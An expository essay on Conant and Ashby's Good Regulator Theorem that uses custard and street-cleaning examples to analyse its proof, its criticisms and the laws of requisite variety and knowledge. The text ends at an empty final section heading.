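# Static and dynamic control models: does a good regulator need a specification of how to act?

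## Regulators, models and specifications

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a regulator is an agent or device that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Examples include a thermostat and a cook who makes the same custard with an unfamiliar stove and bigger eggs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem about regulators. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* documents that researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have since cited the theorem as proof that a successful agent needs an internal model of its world. Whether it proves this depends largely on what "model" means.

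A cook making custard usually has a recipe, and people would call either one a model of how to make custard. An apprentice can learn the dish by watching the cook or by reading the recipe. The cook at work is a *dynamic control model*, a regulating agent in operation whose actions change as the system changes. For example, the cook pulls the pan off the heat when the milk starts to catch. The recipe is a *static control model*, a fixed record of how to act that does nothing until an agent carries it out. This record can also be held in memory, so a cook who knows the recipe by heart still has a static control model when not cooking.

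A *specification* here is whatever determines which action goes with which circumstance (lower the flame when the milk catches, keep stirring while the custard is thin). A recipe is a stored specification. An onlooker could also watch a cook who works entirely by habit and write down what the cook does in each circumstance, but that list might exist only in the onlooker's notebook. Being able to write the rule down therefore doesn't show that the regulator contains it. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and the title of the 1970 paper makes them easier to confuse.

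### Disturbance, system, regulator, outcome

Conant and Ashby take their picture of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which distinguishes five variables by the part each plays. They treat these as sets and illustrate them with an airport:

- D, the disturbances, which would push the outcome away from what is wanted if the regulator did nothing: snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies.
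- S, the events in the system that the regulator acts against, which they also call the reguland: the positions of aircraft, the fuel left in their tanks.
- R, the events in the regulator: what goes on in the control tower.
- Z, all the outcomes that may occur, good and bad.
- G, the part of Z that counts as good.

Their other example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D includes the bird's angle of approach, the wind direction, the changing light and the hunter's awkward stance. S contains the dynamics of the bird and the gun, R the variables in the hunter's brain, and G the events in which the shot hits the bird. The gun is in S because the regulator here is the part that selects the response, and the equipment that carries it out is part of what the regulator has to cope with.

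The formal version needs three functions. A disturbance d produces an event φ(d) in the system and an event ρ(d) in the regulator, and a function ψ combines the two into an outcome. The regulator is good if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G, for every d in D.

The hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits for every combination of angle, wind, light and posture. The sets need no numerical scale. Conant and Ashby also allow the variables to depend on earlier moments, so the scheme covers regulators with memory.

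None of the five sets has an obvious place for a recipe. R consists of events (the values that the regulator's variables take as disturbances come and go), whereas a recipe is a fixed record. The recipe could appear only in ρ, the function from disturbances to the regulator's responses. But one can write down ρ for any regulator that responds consistently, whether or not anything inside the regulator stores it.

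The theorem itself uses a different test of success: regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as small as possible. Entropy measures in bits how spread out the outcomes are. Custard that always comes out smooth has an entropy of zero, while custard that comes out smooth half the time and lumpy the other half has an entropy of one bit. Entropy is useful because it works even when one can classify outcomes but not measure them. The paper's examples are the species of fish in a trawler's catch and the chain of amino acids that a ribosome produces.

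But custard that curdles every time also scores zero. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows an example from a tutorial by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F counts as a good regulator by this test. Thobani reports a reviewer's more charitable reading, that perhaps Conant and Ashby thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice. That seems reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, but less so for the hunter, who can get a perfectly uniform outcome by missing every bird.

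### Acting on the cause and acting on the error

A regulator can detect a disturbance before or after it causes an error. Conant and Ashby illustrate both cases with a cow. When the cow's blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. This is error-controlled regulation, now more often called feedback control. The regulator responds to a gap between the outcome and its target, so it can act only after a gap appears. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain will show a rise with no fall beforehand. This is cause-controlled regulation, in which the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and responds to it before an error occurs.

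Ashby had made a similar point earlier with the example of a bath that must stay at a steady temperature. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) quotes the thought he gave the bath's ideal regulator, "I see someone coming with a cold flask". A cook uses cause control when lowering the flame because the pan is thinner than usual, and error control when taking the custard off the heat once the first lumps appear.

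Conant and Ashby object to feedback because it leaves this residue. Drawing on Conant's 1969 work, they argue that an error-controlled regulator can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero, because it gets information about the disturbance only through the effects. A regulator with direct information about the cause can in principle be perfect. They call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and consider cause-controlled regulation for the rest of the paper, adding that much of what they prove also holds for error control.

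Many working control devices run on feedback, but Harwood's explainer introduces the theorem with a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z, and has no access to S. He concluded that the theorem does not apply to thermostats, or to any control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can repeat the diagram over successive moments, so that each outcome feeds into the next action, but Kennaway did not accept this fix. Conant and Ashby do claim to cover error control, but in the arrangement they describe, the regulator gets its information through S. In their own example, a cow whose blood cools is responding to its blood temperature, which is the quantity it keeps steady.

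### What "model" can mean

In a bracketed remark, Conant and Ashby distinguish the regulator as an object from the set of events in it, and they set the two in different type. The paper's title is about the object, but the theorem, whose proof is covered in the next section, is about the events. In the simplest of the best regulators, the events R are a function of the events S. For the cook, the object is a person with a memory, habits and perhaps a cookery book, and the events include deciding to stir or to lower the flame. If these events follow the state of the custard in a regular way, we learn how the cook behaves, but not what the cook has in memory.

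They also speak of static and working models, a different distinction from the one between static and dynamic control models above, though both contrast a fixed thing with a running one. Their simplest static model is a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about 1/100 scale. A working model also reproduces a process in time, such as a flow of electrons through a net of conducting sheets that follows the flow of underground water in Arizona in real time. Both are models *of* something, but neither records how to act. A mason would have to work out the steps to build a cathedral from the replica, and the electrons don't regulate the water. In *Reflections on dynamics, adaptation and control*, Van Ments and Treur use the terms differently again. They call a mental model static if it is about a state and dynamic if it is about a process, so a memorised recipe would be dynamic.

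Conant and Ashby then try to say what a model is, and they admit that they have trouble doing so. Their first example is a replica of Chartres cathedral, which has the same scale in every direction. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, so its vertical and horizontal scales differ. A Mercator map distorts more, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. The series can continue to "maps" that only a mathematician could describe, and no natural boundary separates models from non-models along the way. Working models also depart from exact scaling, since a model sailing boat does not behave in simple proportion to a real one.

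The mathematical notions of homomorphism and isomorphism seem to offer a remedy. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure but may merge distinct states, and an isomorphism preserves structure without merging any. For example, a washing machine cycles through four stages: fill, wash, drain and spin. If its display has one light for "water moving" (fill and drain) and another for "drum turning" (wash and spin), the lights alternate. You can predict the next light from the current one, even though you cannot tell filling from draining, so the display is a homomorphic image of the machine. A display with four lights, one for each stage, would be isomorphic to the machine. If the display instead had one light for fill and wash and another for drain and spin, each light would sometimes be followed by itself and sometimes by the other, and you could no longer predict the next light from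 the current one alone. There would still be a mapping from stages to lights, but it would not preserve the order of the stages.

Conant and Ashby found that isomorphism has one clear meaning in group theory, where it started, but acquires many others when extended. For two machines, one can ask for three separate mappings, between their states, their inputs and their outputs, or allow a single mapping that mixes states with inputs. One can also treat the machines as black boxes and compare only their inputs and outputs. Conant and Ashby conclude that there seem to be "as many definitions possible to isomorphism as to model", and concede that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

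The definition they settle on is this: there is a mapping h such that, for every disturbance d,

ρ(d) = h(φ(d)).

For every disturbance, the regulator takes the action that h pairs with the resulting state of the system. If small eggs and a cool stove both leave the custard thin in the same way, the cook responds to both in the same way. The paper describes this form as essentially the black-box one. This is surprising because a black-box comparison leaves out what is inside, yet the paper ends by telling neurologists what a brain must do.

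Unlike the washing machine's display, h does not have to preserve any order of stages. It only has to assign one action to each state, and it may assign the same action to all of them. Thobani imagines a golf putter that can strike at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees, on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator keeps to one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so it meets the definition, but it models nothing. Harwood likewise declines to call a regulator a model of the system if it always does the same thing.

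Erdogan (2021), in *Good Regulator Theorem*, gives h the better name of *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each observed circumstance. A model, in that field, takes any state together with any action and gives the probabilities of what happens next. Such a *world model* can be used to predict the results of actions nobody has tried. The policy "take it off the heat when it thickens" can't be used to predict what would happen to the custard if it were left on.

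Much of the literature does not distinguish these senses. In the Principia Cybernetica Web entry *Law of Regulatory Models*, Krippendorff writes that a good regulator "must be (contain)" a model, as though the two verbs were interchangeable. Seligman and colleagues, in a paper included in Thobani's survey, use the theorem to support the claim that brains contain representations they use to simulate possible futures, which is far more than h provides. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They adopt Seth and Tsakiris's distinction between *being* a model and *having* one. For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model because it behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the system. Virgo and colleagues say that it has a model when an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment. They stress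 that the observer contributes part of this interpretation and that the beliefs may be trivial.

*Homunculomorphisms • 2*, a blog post replying to the mathematician John Baez, distinguishes analogical models, which share a structure with something else, from logical models, which satisfy a theory. In the logical sense, a successful afternoon of cooking is, if anything, a model of the recipe, rather than the other way around. The post adds that a regulator might have knowledge or competence in the form of a theory or some other data structure without having either type of model. Such a regulator would have a stored specification but no model.

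### Scholten's key

Scholten, whose tutorial included the example of the overheated room, also wrote a more philosophical paper, *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens* (2010). His examples include a key, a street map, a menu and the dance of a bee. They are a good test of the vocabulary because how we classify them depends on the question we are asking.

A key is inert until someone turns it, and its shape fits the lock, but it contains no instructions for the person holding it. A street map is also inert. It represents the streets without specifying a route, so a driver can use it for journeys the mapmaker never considered. This makes it closer to a world model than to a recipe. A menu pairs each order with a dish and is useless for predicting anything else about the kitchen. The bee's dance is harder to classify, because whether something is a static or a dynamic control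 model depends on who is regulating what. The dancer is an agent in motion, but the bees that follow the dance use it as directions to carry out later.

According to Scholten's summary of the theorem, which Baez quotes in a 2016 blog post, an agent that pursues a goal against a source of obstacles has to behave so reliably and predictably that its behaviour can serve as a representation of those obstacles. On this account, the behaviour itself is the model, and the agent is not required to consult a map, a menu or any other record.

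### Three separate questions

Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof addresses whether a good regulator must take the same action whenever the system is in the same state. They conclude that it must, except that it may vary its actions at random where the variation makes no difference to the outcome.

A good regulator may not need a model of the system, if a model means something that could be used to predict how the system would respond to untried actions. For example, a cook who follows a recipe exactly may make excellent custard without knowing why the hot milk has to be added slowly or what would happen if it were added all at once.

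A good regulator may not need a stored specification of how to act. The cook with the recipe has one, but another cook, who understands what heat does to eggs and works out each step at the stove, may have a world model and no recipe. The putter at 63 degrees is perfectly regular and predicts nothing, but someone set its angle. Whether it has a stored specification depends on whether a setting that never changes counts as one or is just part of how the putter is built.

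## What Conant and Ashby's theorem says and how the proof works

Conant and Ashby prove that in the simplest of the best regulators, a mapping h: S → R determines the action from the state of the system. "Best" again means that H(Z) is minimal, and "simplest" is defined only in the last step of the proof. The proof is about a page long and needs one fact about entropy.

### The set-up

The proof starts from a list of the system's possible states, a list of the regulator's possible actions, and an outcome function ψ, which maps each pair of action and state to an outcome. Conant and Ashby also assume a probability distribution p(S), which gives the frequency of each state. The regulator cannot change any of these.

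The regulator's behaviour is the part that can vary. They describe it by a conditional distribution p(R|S), the probability of each action in each state. A cook who sees the milk catching might lower the flame nine times in ten and lift the pan the tenth time. Together p(S) and p(R|S) fix how often each pair of state and action comes up. Since ψ turns every pair into an outcome, they also fix the probability p(z) of each outcome, and with it the entropy

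H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The problem is then to choose the p(R|S) that minimizes H(Z), for a fixed p(S) and ψ. A regulator that reaches this minimum is *optimal*. This formulation no longer includes the disturbances D or the set G of good outcomes from the five-part picture of regulation.

### The lemma

An optimal regulator may take different actions on different occasions when the system is in the same state, but by the lemma, all of those actions must lead to the same outcome. For example, a cook may toss a coin to choose between two ways of stirring a custard only if both produce the same custard.

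The fact about entropy is that H(Z) falls when a common outcome becomes more common at the expense of a rarer one. Harwood explains why by splitting the entropy into parts. Take any two outcomes, and let λ be the probability that one or the other occurs. Then

H(Z) = g(λ) + λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y),

where g(λ) is the uncertainty about whether the outcome is one of these two, H(Z′) is the uncertainty about which of the two it is, and H(Y) is the uncertainty among all the others. If we move probability from one of the two outcomes to the other, λ stays the same, and so do g(λ) and H(Y). Only H(Z′) changes. The uncertainty of a two-way choice is greatest at fifty-fifty and shrinks as the split becomes more lopsided.

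Suppose the lemma is false. Then some optimal regulator, in some state s, sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and these lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as common as z₂, counting over all the states. If we change the regulator slightly, so that in state s it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less, the probability of z₁ rises by some Δ, the probability of z₂ falls by Δ, and the other outcomes' probabilities stay the same. The probabilities of z₁ and z₂ are now further apart, so H(Z) has fallen. But H(Z) was already at its minimum, which is a contradiction. If z₂ is the more common outcome, the same argument works with the shift in the other direction.

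The argument compares how common the two outcomes are overall, not in state s, so the action that suits one state can depend on what happens in the others. The lemma also allows the regulator to do anything in states that never occur, since these contribute nothing to H(Z).

### One action for each state

To finish the proof, we take an optimal regulator and, in each state, keep only one of the actions it uses there. By the lemma, the discarded actions led to the same outcome as the one we kept, so p(Z) hasn't changed and the new regulator is still optimal. Its p(R|S) now contains only ones and zeros, so it is a function from states to actions, and this function is h.

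Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense", meaning that the state fully determines the regulator's action. Simplicity in this sense doesn't depend on the number of different actions, the length of the rule or the amount of machinery, so a function that assigns a different action to each of a million states is as simple as one that assigns the same action to all of them.

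Conant and Ashby conclude that a designer looking for the best regulator need only search the functions from S to R. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 of these, whereas describing a regulator that may randomise requires eight probabilities, each anywhere from zero to one.

### A worked example

Let a custard have three possible outcomes: 1 is smooth, 2 is lumpy and 3 is burnt. The cook may find the pan in any of four equally likely states and can do one of three things about it. The outcome function ψ is this table:

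| Action | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A cook who always does the same thing, whether a, b or c, gets one outcome half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The entropy is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

With the policy a, a, b, b (action a in the first two states, b in the last two), the custard comes out smooth in every state, so H(Z) is zero.

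To illustrate the lemma, suppose the cook follows this policy except in s1, where a coin decides between a and b. In that state, a gives smooth custard and b gives lumpy custard. The custard is then smooth seven times in eight, and H(Z) is about 0.54 bits. Smooth is the more common outcome, so the proof shifts probability towards a. Always taking a in s1 reduces the entropy to zero, while always taking b there would raise it to 0.81 bits.

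A cook who tosses a coin to choose between a and c in s1 still gets smooth custard, because both actions produce it there. This cook does as well as one who follows a, a, b, b, but no function from states to actions describes what the coin-tossing cook does. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models of the system, but comment that all of them are "unnecessarily complex".

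Under the policy a, a, b, b, the cook takes the same action in s1 and s2, and the same action in s3 and s4. Someone who saw only the cook's actions would learn which half of the table the pan's state was in, which is one of the two bits needed to identify it. This cook counts as a model of the pan, and the cook who tosses the coin in s1 does not. Yet an observer would learn slightly more about the state from the second cook, about 1.16 bits, because action c occurs only in s1.

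The cook could also have a fourth action, d, which produces smooth custard in every state, such as throwing away the pan and opening a tin. Always doing d gives an entropy of zero. This policy is deterministic, so it is a simplest optimal regulator, and h exists, with h(s) = d for every s. But the action carries no information about the state. The table compares the policies.

| Policy in s1, s2, s3, s4 | Outcome | H(Z) in bits | Bits that the action reveals about the state |
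|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | varies | 1.5 | 0 |
| a, a, b, b | always smooth | 0 | 1 |
| a or c at random, a, b, b | always smooth | 0 | 1.16 |
| c, a, b, b | always smooth | 0 | 1.5 |
| b, c, a, c | always lumpy | 0 | 1.5 |
| d, d, d, d | always smooth | 0 | 0 |

All the policies with zero entropy are optimal, and all of these except the one with the coin toss are also simplest. Depending on the policy, the cook's actions provide anywhere from none to three quarters of the information about the pan. The theorem guarantees that h exists but sets no minimum on how much of the system it reflects.

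### Two optimal outcomes

The policy b, c, a, c gives lumpy custard every time. The entropy of the outcome is zero, so this policy is optimal too. Conant and Ashby assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same p(Z), which is false here. They say that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof without essentially affecting it, but they don't show this.

They are right, though, because the lemma compares one optimal regulator with a slightly altered copy of itself. The copy would have an entropy below the minimum, which is a contradiction whether or not an unrelated regulator reaches the same minimum with a different outcome. The second step also holds, since it doesn't change the chosen regulator's p(Z). John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post that criticises the theorem and then tries to repair it, also treats the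 assumption as a way to save work.

Mixing the two policies doesn't work, however. A cook who tosses a coin each day to choose between the smooth policy and the lumpy one produces each outcome half the time, which raises H(Z) to one bit.

Conant and Ashby also assume that p(S) stays constant, though they say it may drift slowly and that h will then change with it. Whether h has to change depends on the case. The policy a, a, b, b remains optimal whatever the frequencies of the four states, because it gives the same outcome in all of them. But h may have to change for a cook who can choose between smooth and lumpy custard in only one state, which occurs two days in ten. The custard is always smooth in a second state, which occurs five days in ten, and always lumpy in a third, which occurs three days in ten. The optimal choice in the first state is smooth, which gives an outcome entropy of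 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for lumpy. If the third state then becomes more common than the second, the optimal choice becomes lumpy.

### The missing goal

This is a strange way for a good regulator to behave, and it comes from the change of criterion. Conant and Ashby's first definition of regulation, on which every outcome has to lie in G, does include a goal. Their own formula for it is

ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ,

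and it is hard to read. John Baez wrote in his 2016 blog post that he got stuck on the paper, because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and doesn't clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of the theorem. He offered a guess at its essential core instead. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, decodes the formula with the help of the regulation games in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Keep only the cells of the outcome table that contain a good outcome. For each disturbance, the regulator's move has to come from one of the cells that remain.

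In the custard table, if only smooth custard is acceptable, the allowed actions are a or c in s1, a in s2, and b in s3 and s4. The policy b, c, a, c fails this test. But the proof uses only H(Z), not the formula.

A comment under Wentworth's post gives a more worrying example, a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If the authorities fight this, they will not always succeed, but if they do nothing, the streets will reliably be full of rubbish. Doing nothing minimises the entropy, which makes the authorities a good regulator with a "model" of the town. The commenter relied on hidden random influences and admitted that these fit badly with the theorem, in which the action and the state determine the outcome.

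Suppose a crew can sweep a street each day. On seven days in ten the litter is light, and sweeping leaves the street clean. On the other three it is so heavy that sweeping makes no difference. A crew that sweeps every day gets a clean street 70% of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A crew that never sweeps gets a filthy street every day, so the entropy is zero, which makes this policy optimal by the theorem's measure. The only other optimal policy without randomness is to sweep only on heavy days, which also leaves the street filthy every day. Under this policy, states and actions correspond one-to-one, so an onlooker could tell from the crew's behaviour what kind of day it was.

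One reply to the comment was that "good" meant only good at keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby state this criterion openly. That is true, but it gives up the connection with survival that they need when they apply the theorem to the brain. Another reply was that one can choose Z freely and so build the goal into it. In this proposal, each outcome gets some coin flips, more of them the worse it is, and the results of the flips count as part of Z. Bad outcomes then add entropy, which counts against them when a regulator minimises the total. A further comment pointed out that the total still includes the spread of the original outcomes, so the number of flips needs a correction for the minimum to coincide with the best average result. The person who proposed the coin flips conceded that the original proof doesn't cover them. That proof requires the outcome to be a function of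 the action and the state, and with coin flips it no longer is.

### What the regulator can see

Wentworth's main objection is that Conant and Ashby's proof treats the regulator as if it could observe the system's state, S, directly. They introduce a regulator that has to act on some input, which Wentworth calls X, and that would make the regulator a distribution p(R|X). In the proof they choose p(R|S) instead, and they don't point out that this is a different problem.

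The difference matters in the custard example. If the cook can't tell s2 from s3, the cook has to take the same action in both, and no action gives the same outcome in both. The lowest entropy any policy can then achieve is 0.81 bits. The policy a, a, b, b achieved zero entropy only because the cook always knew the state of the pan.

It also makes the conclusion rather empty. If the regulator receives S as its input and doesn't act at random, its action is a function of S by definition. Wentworth gives the extreme case of a regulator that outputs its input unchanged, which would count as a model of the system however complicated the system is.

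Wentworth thinks that Conant and Ashby probably meant a better theorem, which can be obtained by a small change to theirs. In his version, the regulator sees X, which is assumed to contain enough information to work out the state S. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves *as if* it first worked out S from X and then chose its action from S alone. This is a substantive claim because X may also contain a great deal that has no bearing on the state. A cook with one habit for small eggs on a cool stove and another for large eggs on a hot one might always act like someone who had worked out the state of the pan, without ever working it out. Wentworth says explicitly that the repaired theorem doesn't show that the regulator reconstructs S internally. He adds further conditions, in a replacement theorem, to show that.

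The change also makes the theorem depend more on the word "simplest". Suppose that small eggs and a cool stove both leave the pan in state s1. The cook responds to small eggs with action a and to a cool stove with action c, and the custard is smooth either way. The cause always determines the action, so the cook never acts at random. Yet in s1 the cook does a on some days and c on others, so the action isn't a function of the state. To exclude this cook, "simplest" has to mean that the regulator doesn't act at random and also ignores any difference between causes that doesn't affect the state. The point applies to the cause-controlled regulators that Conant and Ashby prefer, because these respond to the disturbance directly.

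*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), another blog post, misses this. It calls the theorem correct but trivial and claims to strengthen it by showing that every optimal regulator's action, simple or not, is a function of the state. The cook with two responses to s1 is a counterexample.

### The title and the proof

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on it, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the paper doesn't strictly succeed even in its own terms, because it shows only that some good regulators are models. One could defend the title by defining "good" to include simplicity, as Harwood does in his restatement, though he leaves readers to decide whether this is convincing.

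The theorem also covers only regulators that achieve exactly the minimum entropy. A cook who follows a, a, b, b but takes b by mistake once in every thousand visits to s1 has an entropy of about 0.003 bits. In practice that is excellent regulation, but the lemma doesn't apply to it.

Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system. An isomorphism merges no states. In the custard example, any mapping from the four states to the three actions must merge some states, yet perfect regulation is possible, so the proof can't establish an isomorphism. They use the word for a weaker relation, ρ(d) = h(φ(d)), which is their definition of a model. Someone who knows the system's response can use this relation to work out the regulator's, but generally not the reverse.

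*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* is right that, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a constant function is "isomorphic" to any function. The post attributes this fault to a failure of transitivity (if A matches B and B matches C, then A should match C), but the simpler problem is that the relation holds in only one direction. The post also asks what it could mean for a regulator to use or know the state of the system. It might mean that the regulator needs the state to compute its action, or that an onlooker could recover the state from the action. Neither follows from the theorem, as shown by any case in which the state doesn't affect the outcome.

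Conant and Ashby are more accurate in one of their comments, where they write that the regulator must be "a homo- or isomorphism" of the system when both respond to the same disturbance. The proof doesn't show which of the two it must be, and even "homomorphism" is accurate only in the black-box sense.

The abstract and closing discussion also shift from being a model to *making* one. In the discussion, Conant and Ashby write that the theorem makes model-making obligatory rather than optional. They argue that anyone who has succeeded at regulation must have built a sufficiently similar model, either explicitly or in the course of improving the regulator. They also claim that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the proof only compares finished distributions p(R|S) and identifies the ones with the lowest entropy. It doesn't address how a regulator learns or is built,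 so it would apply equally to one that came about by accident.

Wentworth writes that this "may be the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematical paper. He considers the claim false if making a model means, as it usually does, reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The worked example supports him, because a cook can satisfy the theorem by following a, a, b, b without any idea of what c would do in s3.

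Harwood calls the theorem a neat result about random variables and entropy, and thinks it would cause less confusion if nobody took it to be about models. At most, he would allow that a deterministic dependence on the state is necessary, though far from sufficient, for a regulator to model its environment. It may not even be necessary, since a cook who understood custard completely could still toss a coin between a and c in s1, knowing that the choice made no difference.

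The result that remains is of some use to a designer who can observe the state of a system and has chosen an outcome variable whose spread is worth reducing, because it shows that randomising brings no advantage. Randomising does help in some other problems. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who never randomises is easy to beat because the opponent can learn the pattern. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's opponent, but their proof fixes p(S) in advance, so this opponent never adapts to what the regulator does.

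Conant and Ashby's paper has still kept its standing. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* introduces it in the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* and presents today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. Other recent authors are more wary. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) calls the theorem influential but notes complaints that its definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…* (2025) takes inspiration from the idea of defining a model by an isomorphism, but finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in the real world.

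Some people accept the strong reading even though they argue against some of its applications. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious, because a thermostat contains a model of room temperature and nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. But it fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model, which Conant and Ashby didn't prove.

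## Why something must select a regulator's actions

The best argument that a good regulator needs a specification starts from Conant and Ashby's remark that looking for the best regulator means searching the mappings from S to R. Most of these mappings regulate badly, so if a regulator has one of the few that work, it is reasonable to ask what selected that mapping.

### Counting the policies

Three of the 81 policies in the custard example have zero entropy. The policies (a, a, b, b) and (c, a, b, b) always give smooth custard, and (b, c, a, c) always gives lumpy custard. No policy always burns the custard, because no action burns it in s1.

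We can measure the selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Going from 81 policies to the three with zero entropy takes log₂(81/3), or about 4.75 bits. Going from 81 to the two that always give smooth custard takes log₂(81/2), or about 5.3 bits. The extra 0.6 bits rule out the policy that always gives lumpy custard. Picking a single policy would take 6.3 bits, but the cook can choose between the last two by tossing a coin, since both give smooth custard.

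A cook who picked one of the 81 policies at random would have about one chance in forty of always making smooth custard. The odds get worse quickly as the number of states grows. With twenty states and one right action out of three in each, the chance is one in 3.5 billion, and the selection required is about 32 bits.

So a regulator that copes with many different circumstances has one of very few good policies among an enormous number of bad ones. Luck is a poor explanation for this, so something must have selected the policy, and on this argument it was a specification.

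### Requisite variety

Fourteen years before the theorem, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had worked out a limit on what any regulator can do. He presents regulation as a game. The disturbance D picks a row of a table, and the regulator R, who can see which row it is, picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. This is his smallest table, with the outcomes relabelled x, y and z:

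| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | x | z |
| 2 | x | z | y |
| 3 | z | y | x |

If the target is x, R can answer 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and get x every time. Other sets of answers give always y or always z. But if R can only play α, all three outcomes occur, because no outcome appears twice in a column. If R can choose between two columns, at least two outcomes still occur.

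More generally, suppose a table has r rows and c columns, and no outcome appears twice in any column. To get the same outcome in another row, R has to move to another column, so one outcome can cover at most c rows. R therefore can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. If we measure each variety by its logarithm, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's actions. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety and sums it up by saying that only variety can destroy variety. In one of his examples, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives.

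Often a single action copes with several disturbances. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column and subtracting log k from the bound. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the reduction as K and attributes it to buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where E stands for the outcomes that matter. A tortoise's shell is nearly all buffering, since it protects against blows and bites without the tortoise having to tell them apart.

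For each action in the custard example, the largest number of states that share an outcome is two, so K is one bit. The four states have two bits of variety, so the cook needs at least two different actions (one bit of variety) to get the same custard every time. The policy a, a, b, b uses exactly two.

Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a rectangular table, and no new device or material could get around it. For the same reason, it applies equally to a regulator that follows written instructions and one that doesn't, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

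### Requisite knowledge

A photographer who has twenty settings and doesn't know which one suits the subject will get it right about one time in twenty. In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and C. Joslyn make it a separate law that a regulator with enough different actions must also "know" which one to select for a given disturbance. In the simplest case, they represent this knowledge as a mapping from disturbances to actions, or as a set of "if this condition, then that action" rules. Without it, a regulator has to try actions blindly, and the more disturbances there are, the less likely it is to pick the right one.

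More variety can therefore make things worse for a regulator that doesn't know how to use it. Principia Cybernetica Web's entry on requisite variety recommends always maximising internal variety, to be prepared for anything. But the site's unfinished entry, *Law of Requisite Constraint*, warns against having too much and recommends an intermediate amount. Maximising variety makes sense only if the regulator's knowledge of what to do grows along with the number of things it can do.

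Heylighen and Joslyn also give a formula, which they credit to Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

The new term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the disturbance. They interpret zero as complete knowledge and a value equal to H(R) as complete ignorance. In Ashby's game, if the three disturbances are equally likely and the regulator picks a column at random, H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1.58 bits. The two terms cancel, so the regulator's variety does not help it regulate.

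But "knowledge" is too strong a word for what this term measures, which is how firmly the disturbance fixes the action, whether or not the action is any use. A regulator that always answers 1 with α, 2 with β and 3 with γ has an H(R|D) of zero, which counts as complete knowledge, yet it gets y, z and x, so it controls nothing. The formula still holds, because it only gives a lower bound on the entropy of the outcomes. For the cook who deals with every pan by opening a tin, H(R) and H(R|D) are both zero, so the cook counts as having complete knowledge and complete ignorance at the same time, and all the regulation comes from the buffering.

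Heylighen and Joslyn say that their principle is equivalent to Conant and Ashby's theorem, but their verbal statement of it is stronger because it requires the action to be the right one for the disturbance. The count of policies captures this requirement better than H(R|D) because it separates policies that work from those that are merely consistent.

### Where the selection can come from

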